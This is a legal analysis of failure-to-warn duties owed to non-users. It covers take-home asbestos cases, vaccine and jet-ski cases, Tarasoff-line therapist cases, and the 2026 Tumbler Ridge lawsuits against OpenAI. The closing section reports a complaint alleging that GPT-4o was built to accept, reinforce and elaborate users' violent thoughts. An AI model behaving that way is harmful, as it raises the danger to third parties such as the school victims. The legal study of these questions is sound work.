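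The court went further than it needed to. It reasoned that buyers can inspect the car and choose a reputable make and dealer, so any distinction between buyers and bystanders should "extend greater liability in favor of the bystanders".

Lawyers for non-users can quote this effectively, but it is an argument for safer cars and gives little support to a failure-to-warn claim. Bystanders who cannot choose or inspect a product usually have little use for a warning about it. Even with a warning, the driver who died could hardly have avoided every station wagon of that make.

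In April 2026, a month after the climate decision, Maryland's highest court applied similar reasoning to take-home asbestos exposure in *Quinn v. General Electric*. Between mid-1963 and late 1964, Willard Phillips and his coworkers applied asbestos insulation to two General Electric turbines at the Chalk Point power plant in Maryland. They had nowhere to shower or change, so Phillips went home in his work clothes every day, and his wife, later Jo Ann Allen, shook and washed them every other day. She never visited the plant, but she developed mesothelioma, sued in the District of Columbia in 2020, and died the following year.

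Her warning and negligence claims failed in the trial court, and her estate did not appeal on them. It appealed on the claim that the insulated turbines were defective in design. The District's highest court asked Maryland's whether someone in Allen's position had to prove that General Electric owed her a duty. Watts, writing for the court, answered that she did not. She had to prove the same four things as a user:

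- the product was defective when it left the seller's control;
- it was unreasonably dangerous;
- the defect caused the injury;
- the product was expected to reach her, and did reach her, without substantial change.

General Electric argued that a bystander had to be present when and where somebody used the product. Watts replied that this ignored how asbestos hurts people, since the fibres can travel and then lie dormant in the body for years. She required foreseeable contact with the product but, unlike courts in some other states, did not require proof that the injury was foreseeable. She distinguished *Farrar* and *Gourdine* because neither included a design claim. In warning claims, every claimant must still prove duty.

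The same division appears in *CertainTeed*. The Georgia court held that the company did not owe Fletcher a warning, but let her continue with her claim that the pipes were badly designed. Georgia courts judge a design by weighing its danger against the product's usefulness and the burden of making it safer. A lower court had found that the company failed to show there was no evidence of a defect, and the company did not contest that finding before the state's highest court. The design claim therefore survived, though Fletcher still had to prove it.

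| Case | Non-user | Warning claim | Defective-product claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Elmore* (Cal. 1969) | Driver of the other car | Not at issue | Allowed |
| *Gourdine* (Md. 2008) | Motorist killed by a driver on insulin | Refused | None made |
| *Farrar* (Md. 2013) | Worker's granddaughter | Refused | Not at issue |
| *CertainTeed* (Ga. 2016) | Worker's daughter | Refused | Survived |
| *Schatz* (Md. App. 2018) | Worker's wife | Refused | Not at issue |
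| *Baltimore* (Md. March 2026) | Three local governments | Refused, as a fallback ground | Dismissed below, no appeal |
| *Quinn* (Md. April 2026) | Worker's wife | Failed below, no appeal | Allowed without proof of duty |

In these states, a non-user usually has a better claim to a safer product than to a warning. This is sensible up to a point, because a safer design protects people even when the maker cannot find them and they could do nothing with a warning. A court hearing a design claim therefore does not have to ask whether a warning would have reached anyone or whether they would have acted on it.

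Fletcher's design claim is open in principle to the same "almost infinite universe" of people as her warning claim, but this did not trouble the Georgia court. It said the earlier decision concerned employers and did not govern product design. But if the number of potential claimants were the decisive objection, it should have defeated both claims. Courts probably tolerate a large class in design cases because the need to prove a defect limits the number of successful claims. If Henderson and Twerski are right, the need to prove an inadequate warning screens out far fewer.

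A company that defeats a warning claim may weaken its defense against a design claim. In design cases, Georgia courts consider, among other factors, how effective warnings are and whether the user can avoid the danger. If a maker persuades a judge that no warning could have protected the family at home, the family has a good argument that the product should have been safer.

Watts confined the holding in *Quinn* to asbestos and to members of a user's household, declined to define "bystander", and left open whether non-users of other products might have to prove more. The District's highest court, which had asked for the ruling, was the first to act on it. *Appellate Court Vacates Asbestos Duty Ruling After Maryland High Court Decision* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in late May that the court had set aside the trial court's decision and sent the case back, but Allen's estate still has to prove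 the defect.

It also has to prove that the product had left the seller's control. Products Liability Law Reporter's *Westinghouse not liable for strict liability design defect* (2024) describes a Maryland case in which another worker's wife fell ill. The claim failed because Westinghouse, which assembled and installed the turbine, still controlled it at the time of the exposure. Watts kept the requirement, so sellers can presumably still make the same argument. That argument could matter for an AI model that never leaves its developer's computers. The contact requirement could matter even more, since a patient whose hospital loses its records in a cyberattack has not come into contact with a model in any ordinary sense.

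### What cheap communication changes

The obvious reply to Wilner's remark about home computers and social media is that a company that discovered a danger to strangers today could publish a warning within the hour, at almost no cost, and the strangers could find it on their phones. The argument that a maker cannot reach non-users is much weaker than it was in 1968.

Cheap communication has not eliminated the difficulty of warning non-users. People may not read a posted warning, and if a thousand companies posted at once, each warning would be hard to notice. In the formula for a warning's benefit, cheap communication increases the number of people reached and lowers the cost per person, but the share who notice may well fall.

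If courts require a relationship between the parties because a company cannot easily warn people it does not know, better communication weakens that objection to a duty. Wilner seems to have reasoned partly this way, since he asked whether the duty was feasible "in light of the relationship (or lack of relationship)" between the parties. But *Gourdine* cannot have rested on the difficulty of communicating, because the company could already reach the driver. The judges in that case wanted a closer connection between the company and the man who died, and a public web page would not have supplied one.

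Better communication does little to make a warning effective, because a warning doesn't help people who can't act on it, however quickly it arrives. But it does change whose options a court should consider. Once a company can warn the person at home directly, a judge has to consider what she could have done herself, as well as what the workers could have done. Someone in Farrar's position may have been able to act on a warning, but most people facing an engineered pandemic could do very little with a warning that a particular model might help somebody start one.

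The objection about unlimited claimants may become stronger when a company can post a warning online. A claimant who says the company could have done so has to explain why it owed the warning to her and not to everyone else with an internet connection. In the *Baltimore* case, the oil companies were clearly able to reach the public, since the local governments' own complaints described years of advertising campaigns. In rejecting the warning claims, Booth objected only to the size of the audience and did not mention any difficulty in delivering a warning.

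A non-user who argues that she was owed a warning would therefore do better to show that she belonged to a small group the company could have identified beforehand, as Wilner accepted that household members did, and that the group could have done something specific with the information, than to rely on how easily the company could have told the world.

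## Finding an exception: cases that protected bystanders

Some non-users have won warning cases without showing that the defendant could have warned them. They usually argued that the defendant should have warned someone else, such as the product's user or an employer, who could then have protected them. Maryland's intermediate court rejected that argument in *Schatz*, but courts elsewhere have accepted it, and Maryland's highest court accepted a very similar one in 1975.

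### Warning the user to protect someone else

One evening in June 1969, 17-year-old Nancy Moran and 15-year-old Randy Williams were in a basement in Hillcrest Heights, Maryland, discussing whether a candle was scented. They agreed that it was not. Randy then poured some of Fabergé's Tigress cologne, which the owner of the house used as a laundry deodorant, onto the candle below the flame. The fire flared up and burned Nancy, who was standing nearby.

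According to the Maryland Court of Appeals in *Moran v. Faberge* (1975), the cologne was 82% alcohol and its vapour could ignite at about room temperature. Company officials knew the cologne might be dangerous near a flame. Fabergé printed a fire warning on the spray version but not on this bottle. A jury awarded Nancy and her father nearly $30,000. The trial judge set the verdict aside, and an intermediate court agreed, reasoning that Fabergé could not have foreseen that anyone would pour cologne on a lit candle.

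Maryland's highest court, then called the Court of Appeals, reinstated the verdict and held that Fabergé did not have to foresee the exact accident. It was enough that the company could have foreseen that cologne might come into contact with a flame in the home and injure someone nearby. Judge O'Donnell dissented, citing earlier cases in which the maker had much clearer notice of the danger. One furniture-polish company knew of 32 children who had drunk its polish, ten of whom had died. Tigress, by contrast, had a 27-year record without an accident.

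In this decision, the court read § 388 of the Restatement (Second) more broadly than its wording suggests, saying that the duty to warn covers any reasonably foreseeable use, not only the intended one. That could help someone hurt by foreseeable misuse of a product, including an AI model.

The warning missing in *Moran* was to the cologne's consumers, and nobody suggested that Fabergé should have found Nancy and warned her. This is hard to reconcile with *Schatz*. A defendant could answer that the judges in 1975 never separately considered whether Fabergé owed a duty to a bystander, and that Nancy was in the room and could have read the label herself, unlike a worker's wife at home. But *Moran* is still good law in Maryland, and the state's Court of Appeals relied on it after *Farrar* for the point that warnings are a cheap precaution.

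The product in *Folsom v. Kawasaki Motors Corp. U.S.A* (2007), the federal case from Georgia that Justice Melton cited in *CertainTeed*, already had a label. In May 2002 Seth Folsom was floating on a raft on Lake Hartwell when his girlfriend's 14-year-old cousin came round a headland on a Kawasaki jet ski at nearly full speed. The boy released the throttle, expecting to coast through the turn. A jet ski steers by redirecting the water it pumps out, so it can barely turn with the throttle off, and this one went straight towards the raft. He turned the handlebars both ways without effect. At the last moment he reapplied the throttle, and the back of the jet ski swung round and hit and killed Folsom.

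Kawasaki's label explained the danger, but it was on the hull below the rider's knee, in the middle of a sticker with nine other warnings. A Kawasaki engineer testified that a seated rider could not see it. The boy, who had ridden a jet ski for about two hours in his life, had not noticed any of the labels. Better wording would not have helped someone who never read the label, so Folsom's parents objected to its placement instead.

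Judge Land let that claim go forward. The boy's failure to notice the label could be evidence that it was badly placed, and there was evidence that he would have understood an instruction to keep the throttle on. The parents' design claim failed because the judge excluded their experts. Design claims can be expensive to prove, and a jury can judge the placement of a label much more easily than an alternative steering system.

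The *Folsom* ruling is useful mainly as an example. Land asked whether Kawasaki had adequately warned riders and whether a better warning would have prevented the accident. He did not discuss whether the company owed any duty to a man on a raft.

The justices of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed about that kind of question in *Coombes v. Florio* (2007). David Sacca, who was 75 and had advanced lung cancer, lost consciousness at the wheel in March 2002. His car left the road and killed Kevin Coombes, a ten-year-old standing on the sidewalk. Sacca's doctor, Roland Florio, had prescribed him eight medicines without telling him that their possible side effects included drowsiness and fainting. Kevin's mother sued Florio for failing to warn his patient.

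She had unusually good evidence that a warning would have worked. Florio had told Sacca not to drive during his cancer treatment, and Sacca had obeyed until Florio told him he could start again. It was less clear that the medicines had caused the accident. Nobody established why Sacca passed out, although her expert thought the medicines had probably contributed.

Four of the six justices let the case go ahead, but they did not agree on why:

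- Justice Ireland, with two colleagues, thought a doctor owes a duty to everyone foreseeably at risk from a failure to warn a patient about side effects. He argued that this costs doctors little, since they already have to give the patient the same warning.
- Justice Greaney thought the doctor owes the warning only to the patient, but that other people may sue if they are hurt because the doctor did not give it.
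- Chief Justice Marshall and Justice Cordy dissented. Marshall feared that doctors would start thinking about unknown future claimants when they should be thinking about the patient, and Cordy feared for the confidentiality between them.

Greaney's approach is the most useful of these for a non-user because it separates the people a defendant has to warn from the people who may sue. Florio had to warn only one patient, whom he saw six or seven times a year. Maryland's court treated the two groups as one in *Gourdine*. However, no other justice joined Greaney, and Ireland acknowledged that courts in Georgia, Illinois and Kansas had refused to let non-patients sue.

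A doctor is also better placed than a manufacturer to give this kind of warning. Florio knew Sacca's age, his illnesses and all his prescriptions, and could tell him in person not to drive. A company that sells to thousands of strangers can rarely be so specific, and may have to rely on someone closer to the danger.

### Warning the employer

Robert Ramsey worked at Haveg Industries from 1967 to 1992. For the first twelve years, he made pipes and fittings using asbestos products from two manufacturers, and his wife, Dorothy, washed the dusty uniform he wore home. She sued the manufacturers and died of lung cancer in 2015. Chief Justice Strine's opinion for the Delaware Supreme Court in *Ramsey v. Georgia Southern University Advanced Development Center* (2018) revived her claim, which a lower court had dismissed.

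The main obstacle was a pair of earlier Delaware cases about employers. Tort law distinguishes misfeasance (creating a danger) from nonfeasance (failing to protect someone from an existing danger). A person who creates a danger generally owes a duty of care to those it threatens. Someone who merely fails to help owes no such duty without a special relationship to the victim, so a passer-by has no legal duty to rescue a drowning stranger. In the later case, decided in 2011, a narrow majority classed an employer's failure to keep asbestos dust out of a worker's home as nonfeasance, so the worker's wife had no claim against the employer.

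The manufacturers argued that they could not be in a worse position than Robert Ramsey's employer, Haveg, because they had never met him, while Haveg had controlled how he worked, what he wore home and what he knew. Strine agreed that it would be unfair to hold only the manufacturers liable. But he thought the earlier cases were wrong, and the court overruled them to the extent necessary.

Strine explained the mistake with a "please kick me" sign. Someone who sees the sign on another person's back may have no duty to mention it, but the person who stuck it there does. An employer that makes people work in asbestos dust is like the person who stuck the sign there. Its failure to warn is still an omission, but the law holds it responsible because it created the danger.

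He then readily found that Dorothy was a foreseeable plaintiff, because dusty clothes need washing and a husband or wife often does it. Federal regulators had recognised the danger in their 1972 rules on laundering. The manufacturers therefore owed her a duty of care under § 388.

Dorothy argued that the manufacturers should have warned her directly, but Strine thought this went too far. A manufacturer has to give the employer adequate warnings and instructions for washing the clothes safely. The employer can then tell its workers or, better still, wash the clothes at the plant. The manufacturer does not have to find out who does the laundry in each household, approach local dry cleaners or put out warnings across the communities where it sells.

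A manufacturer that does this has a safe harbor, meaning that the worker's wife generally cannot hold it liable even if the information never reaches the worker. To hold it liable, she would have to prove that the manufacturer *knew* it could not trust the employer to pass the warning on. Strine noted that the Restatement might require a manufacturer to show in each case that relying on the employer was reasonable, but he deliberately gave manufacturers more protection.

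Employers have a safe harbor too. Haveg would not have been liable to Dorothy if it had dealt with the dust at the plant or told Robert how to wash his clothes safely. If a manufacturer warns the employer and the employer does nothing, the worker's wife can sue the employer. If neither gives a warning, she can sue both.

If both companies meet their duties but her husband never passes the warning on, she has no claim against either. Justice Hunstein raised this problem in *CertainTeed*. The Delaware rule accepts some of that risk in exchange for a duty that companies can carry out. It also gives a manufacturer little reason to check whether its warnings are being passed on, because it loses its protection if it learns that the employer is unreliable. A rule based on what the manufacturer should have known would be better for families, but it would cause more disputes over how closely a supplier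 has to watch its customers.

*Ramsey* also answers Judge Wilner's two objections in *Farrar*, that a warning could not have reached the family and would not have helped. Strine would have had the manufacturer warn the employer, which could have provided a laundry. The cases differ partly because Wilner was considering exposure in 1968–69, before the federal rules, whereas Robert Ramsey's exposure continued until 1979. Dorothy's estate might still have had trouble proving what the manufacturers knew in the earlier years.

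The manufacturers warned that more distant claimants would follow in large numbers. Strine replied that the people who had sued in such cases were mostly relatives who had washed a worker's clothes for years. Justia's *Ramsey v. Georgia Southern University Advanced Development Ctr* quotes him as saying that courts could deal with claims from people with briefer exposure if anyone brought them.

The safe harbor depends on the employer having a legal duty to pass the warnings on. Strine wrote that without that duty, the manufacturer's defense would not be "on a firm foundation". A company that warns a trade association or a newspaper cannot assume the same defense applies, because neither has a duty to protect anyone. The same would presumably be true of a frontier AI developer that warned a body with no duty to act.

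### Warning the parent

The contact-polio cases come closest to requiring a warning to the injured non-user. In the Fifth Circuit's *Givens v. Lederle* (1977), Sherry Givens took her baby, Wendy, to a pediatrician for three doses of oral polio vaccine in the winter of 1971–72. Givens had never been vaccinated against polio, and she developed the disease nine days after Wendy's last dose. It permanently paralysed her lower body, and she needed a wheelchair.

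The package leaflet from Lederle, the manufacturer, mentioned reports of paralysis in people close to a vaccinated person, but said that nobody could definitely link any case to the vaccine and that the risk, "if it exists", was at most one in three million doses. The pediatrician found this too vague to pass on. At trial Lederle argued that the vaccine could not cause polio at all, with the vaccine's inventor, Albert Sabin, as a witness. The first jury found for the company. At a second trial, the judge admitted government records of other cases, and the jury awarded Givens $250,000.

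The Fifth Circuit upheld her award on two alternative grounds. First, the pediatrician had testified that he gave the vaccine much as a public clinic would, so Lederle, like Wyeth in *Davis*, had to take definite steps to warn the consumer. Second, even if warning the doctor was enough, as with an ordinary prescription, the jury could find that the leaflet's warning to him was inadequate.

The court also listed what Givens might have done with a proper warning. She could have been vaccinated first, waited until Wendy was older, refused the vaccine altogether, or asked for the injected version, which contains no live virus. Most of these options would have protected her without leaving Wendy permanently unvaccinated. A warning would therefore have been much more useful to her than to Glynn Davis, whose risk of polio was about the same with or without the vaccine.

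Givens did not use the vaccine herself, but she decided on Wendy's behalf and so had the kind of choice that users have. The court even called the person who needed the warning "the consumer". A babysitter who caught polio from changing Wendy's nappies would have a harder case. She could have acted on a warning by getting vaccinated or turning down the job, but she would have had no say in whether Wendy took the vaccine and no reason to be in the doctor's office.

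Other parents have brought similar claims. In *Williams v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a mother said she had caught polio after her baby daughter's vaccination in 1978. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio refused to end the case before trial because the adequacy of Lederle's warning and the cause of her illness were both in dispute. In *Tenuto v. Lederle* (1997), the parent who fell ill was a father, and New York's highest court let him pursue a claim that the pediatrician should have warned the baby's parents. That ruling concerned the doctor's duty, so it supports a claim against a manufacturer less strongly than *Givens* does.

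### Polluted wells and an Indiana statute

By far the largest award to a non-user in this group came in *In re MTBE*, a 2013 decision by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. New York City recovered about $105 million from Exxon after MTBE, a gasoline additive, contaminated the groundwater around city wells in Queens. The jury rejected the city's claim that the gasoline was defectively designed, but found Exxon liable for failure to warn, negligence, trespass and public nuisance. The award therefore does not show how much the city would have recovered for failure to warn alone.

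How much the case helps other non-users depends on whom Exxon should have warned. If it should have warned the people who stored and sold the gasoline, who could have looked after their tanks and reported leaks quickly, the case resembles *Moran* on a much larger scale. If it should have warned the city itself, the case goes further than *Moran*, because the city's water department was not using the product. Even then, the warning would have gone to one public body that could test the water and treat or close a well. The size of the award does not settle whom Exxon should have warned, so anyone citing the case for a duty to non-users needs to check the jury instructions and the evidence on this point.

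Indiana's product liability statute counts a bystander as a consumer if the bystander would reasonably be expected to be near the product during its expected use. In *Stegemoller v. ACandS* (2002), an insulation worker's wife said that asbestos on his clothes had made her ill. She had not been near the insulation when he installed it. The Indiana Supreme Court held that she could sue under the statute because the expected use of such a product includes cleaning the dust off a worker and his clothes.

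That reading of "vicinity" is generous, but it still requires some physical connection with the product. The court also decided only that she was the kind of person who could sue, not that anyone owed her a warning.

### What the successful cases have in common

| Case | Hazard | Person harmed | Person to be warned | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Moran* (Md. 1975) | Flammable cologne | Friend standing nearby | Consumers of the cologne | Damages |
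| *Folsom* (M.D. Ga. 2007) | Jet ski that cannot steer without throttle | Man on a raft | Rider | Allowed to go to trial |
| *Coombes* (Mass. 2007) | Side effects of medicines | Boy on the sidewalk | Patient | Allowed to proceed |
| *Ramsey* (Del. 2018) | Asbestos dust on work clothes | Worker's wife | Employer | Allowed to proceed |
| *Givens* (5th Cir. 1977) | Live polio vaccine | Baby's mother | Doctor, or the mother herself | Damages |
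| *Tenuto* (N.Y. 1997) | Live polio vaccine | Baby's father | Baby's parents | Allowed to proceed |
| *In re MTBE* (2d Cir. 2013) | Gasoline additive in groundwater | New York City | Depends on the trial record | About $105 million, on several grounds |
| *Stegemoller* (Ind. 2002) | Asbestos dust on work clothes | Worker's wife | Not decided | Could sue under the statute |

Only three of these cases ended in damages. In the others, the court allowed the claim to continue without deciding whether the defendant should have given a better warning or whether a better warning would have prevented the injury.

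In the cases where the recipient is clear, that person could have done something specific in response to a warning. The rider could have kept the throttle on, Sacca could have stayed at home, and Haveg could have washed the uniforms. The claimants therefore did not have to argue that the public is generally safer when it knows more. The availability of a specific response is probably the most important thing these cases have in common, because it lets a court answer a defendant who says that a warning would have been useless.

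The size of the group at risk seems to matter less. In most of the cases the group had a natural boundary, such as a household, the area around a product or a water source. But Sacca could have hit anyone near a road in eastern Massachusetts, and the jet ski could have hit anyone on the lake. The boundary probably matters most when the claimant says the defendant should have warned her directly, since the defendant then has to be able to find her. A defendant that only had to warn its own patient or customer did not need to know who else was in danger.

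These features do not guarantee success. The widow in *Gourdine* lost even though she could name the patients who needed the warning and what they should have done. So did the families in *CertainTeed* and *Schatz*, whom the manufacturers could have protected through the workers they lived with. Dorothy Ramsey's claim was very similar to Concetta Schatz's, but courts in neighbouring states decided the two cases in opposite ways within five months of each other. A non-user's chances therefore depend heavily on which state's law applies.

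None of these decisions establishes a duty to warn the general public directly. Strine considered area-wide warnings in *Ramsey* and called such a broad duty impractical, inefficient and unfair. Greaney wrote in *Coombes* that a doctor has no duty to warn other people about a patient who drives. The court in *Davis* suggested posters and advertisements, but these were for people deciding whether to take the vaccine. *In re MTBE* could support a duty to warn a non-user directly if the record shows that Exxon should have warned the city, but warning one water supplier is very different from warning everyone who drinks the water.

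## Identifying the person at risk: the Tarasoff rule and its limits

In those cases, a product or someone's carelessness injured the claimants. An AI model could also help someone who intends to kill, and courts have a separate body of law for deliberate violence. Its leading case, *Tarasoff*, concerns therapists who knew of a patient's threat. It comes closer than anything else in American law to giving strangers a right to be warned by someone who did not create the danger.

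### A threat told to a therapist

In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar was a voluntary outpatient at the University of California's hospital in Berkeley. According to the complaints in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California*, which the Supreme Court of California decided in 1976, he told his psychologist, Lawrence Moore, that he was going to kill a girl when she came home from a summer in Brazil. He did not name her, but Moore could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff.

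Moore and two psychiatrists decided that Poddar should be committed for observation, and Moore asked the campus police for help. Officers took Poddar into custody but thought him rational and released him when he promised to stay away from Tatiana. The head of psychiatry, Harvey Powelson, then asked the police to return Moore's letter, and directed that the copies and Moore's notes be destroyed and that no one try again to detain Poddar. Poddar persuaded Tatiana's brother to share an apartment with him near her home. No one had warned Tatiana or her parents before Poddar killed her on 27 October, shortly after her return.

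Her parents sued, and the trial judge dismissed the case, so the state supreme court had to decide whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim. Justice Tobriner, writing for the majority, started from the ordinary rule that nobody has to control another person's conduct or warn the people it endangers. In a footnote, he called this rule morally questionable and attributed its survival to practical difficulties, such as how to treat a case in which fifty people could have attempted a rescue and none did.

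Under § 315 of the Restatement (Second), the special relationship that creates an exception to the rule can be with either the victim or the dangerous person. The therapists had no relationship with Tatiana, but Tobriner held that their relationship with Poddar was enough. Among other precedents, he relied on cases holding doctors liable for not warning a patient's family about a contagious disease. He also cited a federal case in which the Veterans Administration found a mental patient work on a farm without telling the farmer about his background. The patient borrowed a car, drove to his wife's home and killed her.

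The resulting duty is to *protect* the victim, and a warning is one way to do that. The duty arises once a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence. The therapist must then take reasonable care, which may mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to warn her, calling the police or taking other steps. Warning became the central issue in *Tarasoff* partly because a California statute made the therapists immune from liability for failing to confine Poddar, while they had no immunity for failing to warn.

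The claim could proceed even though Moore had told the police. Justice Mosk agreed that it could, but doubted that the law should require more than Moore had done. The police had held Poddar and extracted a promise from him, but they owed Tatiana no duty because the court found that they had no special relationship with either Poddar or Tatiana.

The American Psychiatric Association objected that therapists' predictions of violence are wrong more often than they are right. Justice Clark, dissenting, cited a study of 989 people whom psychiatrists had thought too dangerous for ordinary mental hospitals. A court ruling forced their transfer to such hospitals, and within a year only seven had done or threatened anything serious enough to send them back. Tobriner replied that therapists need only ordinary professional skill, not perfect foresight, and that some unnecessary warnings were "a reasonable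 price to pay" for saving lives. He added that these therapists had predicted the killing. Mosk would have limited the duty to therapists who had actually predicted violence.

Clark also feared that patients would stop confiding in their therapists. Tobriner accepted that confidentiality mattered and said therapists should not routinely report threats, since patients carry out few of them. He would require disclosure only when necessary to avert danger, and then as discreetly as possible.

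### A threat against a neighbourhood

Four years later, in *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the Supreme Court of California had to decide how the rule applies when a threat could refer to any of several people. The county was holding a youth, James F., and allegedly knew that he was dangerous to young children. He had said that if released he would kill a child in the neighbourhood, but not which one. The county sent him on temporary leave to his mother's house in Piedmont without telling her, the police or local parents about the threat. Within 24 hours, in the garage of that house, he murdered Jonathan Thompson, a boy who lived a few doors away.

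The court held, by five votes to two, that the county had not owed anyone a warning. Justice Richardson wrote that the duty depends on "a prior threat to a specific identifiable victim." He accepted that an agency might also have to warn a readily identifiable "group of victims who can be effectively warned", but he placed Jonathan in "a large amorphous public group of potential targets".

Richardson's reasons were mostly practical. California had about 315,000 people on probation in 1977. He thought that if officials warned the public about every violent offender who had made a vague threat, there would be too many warnings for them to have much effect. People already locked their doors and told their children to beware of strangers. He also thought the warnings would take up staff time, stigmatise the offenders and make officials more reluctant to release anyone.

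He did not think telling the police would have helped either, since they had no duty to act on the information. To protect anyone, they would have had to knock on doors or follow James around the clock. He also thought James's mother was unlikely to tell the neighbours that her son was a danger to their children.

Richardson also quoted a numerical example from a student law review article. Suppose that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test sorts killers from everyone else with 95% accuracy. Among 100,000 people, the test would correctly identify 95 of the 100 killers but also flag 4,995 harmless people, or about 53 for each killer identified. The article used these figures to argue against locking people up based on a prediction. They are less persuasive against warnings, because a mistaken warning usually does much less harm than a mistaken confinement.

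The argument about volume also concerns a wider duty than the Thompsons needed. James had threatened a young child in one neighbourhood and was going to stay at a known address. A warning would have let parents a few doors away keep their children away from one teenager and one house, so it would have been much more useful than a general reminder about strangers.

Tobriner, who had written *Tarasoff*, dissented and said that the majority had misread it. In his view, the county owed a duty of care to any foreseeable victim because it had James in its custody. Whether the victim could be identified affected only what the county should have done. If it could not usefully warn the child, it could warn James's mother. As his custodian, she had a legal duty to control him and might have kept him away from small children. Tobriner compared the county to a doctor who must tell a patient not to drive.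 It would be absurd, he wrote, to say that the doctor owes that duty only to motorists and pedestrians whom the doctor could identify in advance.

Richardson dismissed this as "attenuated conjecture", because no mother could watch a youth of nearly 18 every minute. But that argument concerns causation, which a jury could have considered after hearing her testify. Warning one mother takes almost no effort, and none of the objections to mass warnings applies. Tobriner's approach resembles the one Delaware later took in *Ramsey*, which required the manufacturer to warn the employer because the employer could control the dust.

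Some judges have criticized *Thompson*. In *Anthia Vu and Hung T. Vu v. The Singer Company*, Judge Rothstein followed it because a federal court applying California law had to, but she called its view of foreseeability "myopic".

### How far other states go

Courts elsewhere have disagreed along similar lines. *Brady v. Hopper* (1983) arose from John Hinckley's attempt to assassinate President Reagan, in which he also shot the President's press secretary, James Brady, and two officers. The three men sued Hinckley's psychiatrist, but a federal judge in Colorado dismissed the case because Hinckley had not made specific threats against specific victims. In *Tarasoff*, Tobriner had used a plot against the President as his example of a threat that a therapist would surely have to report. But his example assumed that the therapist knew about the plot, whereas Brady argued that a more careful psychiatrist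 would have discovered the danger.

California's legislature limited therapists' liability in 1985. Under § 43.92 of the Civil Code, a psychotherapist is generally liable for failing to protect someone from a patient only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can satisfy the duty by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

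A federal judge in Nebraska took a broader view in *Lipari v. Sears* (1980). A former psychiatric patient of the Veterans Administration had bought a shotgun from Sears and fired it into an Omaha nightclub, killing one man and wounding his wife. The judge refused to require an identifiable victim and asked whether the Veterans Administration could have foreseen danger to a class of people that included the couple. The state has since adopted a narrower rule for therapists, so *Lipari* is now more useful for its reasoning than as a guide to Nebraska law.

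Washington has kept a broad duty. In *Petersen v. State* (1983), a patient with drug-related mental problems drove through a red light and hit a stranger's car five days after a state hospital released him. The state supreme court held that his psychiatrist had a duty to take reasonable precautions to protect anyone those problems might foreseeably endanger. The court extended this reasoning to outpatients in *Volk v. DeMeerleer* (2016), where a patient killed his former girlfriend and one of her sons. He had talked of suicide and of killing people but had not named either victim to his psychiatrist as a target.

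Pennsylvania's highest court took a position between these in *Maas v. UPMC* (2020). A patient repeatedly said he would kill a neighbour, without naming one, and then killed a woman who lived in his apartment building. The court let her family's case continue because the building's residents were a small enough group for the patient's treatment providers to identify and warn. Under this approach the Thompsons would have had a much better case, although a neighbourhood has less clear boundaries than a building. Colorado takes a similar approach by statute, with an exception to therapists' immunity that covers threats against people identifiable by their association with a particular place or organisation, such as a school.

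### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school before shooting herself. OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after flagging it for concerning behaviour, but did not tell the police, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). She opened a second account. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the second account's contents are not public and that OpenAI says it found the account only after the attack.

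A survivor's family filed the first suit in the Supreme Court of British Columbia on 9 March (Tech Newsday, *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Seven more followed in California in April. In September, teachers, students and a principal who were at the school filed another thirty there (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Later that month, the province announced its own legal action (Mall, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*, 2026).

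The April complaints allege that OpenAI's safety staff judged that the account posed a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting* (2026). The September plaintiffs call OpenAI's silence a "conscious decision", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026). No court has yet tested these allegations.

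OpenAI has said that the activity did not meet its threshold for contacting the police, "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others." It added that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. Both statements appear in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson PC, a law firm that represents plaintiffs. Michigan Public (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the community in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". Such an apology is not an admission that the company had a legal duty to do so.

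If *Tarasoff* applies, the plaintiffs must first show a special relationship. A therapist examines a patient and takes responsibility for treatment, whereas OpenAI supplied a chatbot and reviewed some of the conversations. The plaintiffs in the March claim try to narrow this gap by alleging that OpenAI knowingly let ChatGPT give the shooter "pseudo-psychological treatment" and therefore had a duty to report, according to the extract in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*. OpenAI could answer that the Berkeley police had detained Poddar in person and still owed Tatiana no duty. It could also argue that a company treated as a therapist should get the same limits on liability that California law gives therapists.

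The plaintiffs would not need to prove a special relationship if they could prove that ChatGPT made the attack more likely. The Gebala family alleges in its complaint that OpenAI built GPT-4o, the model in question, to "accept, reinforce, and elaborate users' violent thoughts", which would mean the company contributed to the danger.

The conclusion that OpenAI's staff reached in June 2025 could be decisive. The company's worry about too many reports is serious, because if only one user in a million would kill, a test as accurate as the one in *Thompson* would flag more than 50,000 harmless people for each killer. But the plaintiffs say that trained staff reviewed this account and found a credible risk, which would put OpenAI much closer to Moore's position than to that of a company relying on an automated filter. OpenAI's threshold is also stricter than the *Tarasoff* test because it requires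 the risk to be imminent, whereas Poddar made his threat two months before he killed Tatiana.

The plaintiffs then have to show that OpenAI could have identified the victims. If the conversations mentioned the school, its pupils and staff were a known group at one address, much like the residents in *Maas*, and might count under *Thompson* as a group that OpenAI could effectively have warned. If the shooter wrote only about gun violence in general, the *Thompson* majority would probably treat the victims as part of the amorphous public. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the shooter's use of its products, and in October the company asked a court to review the order.

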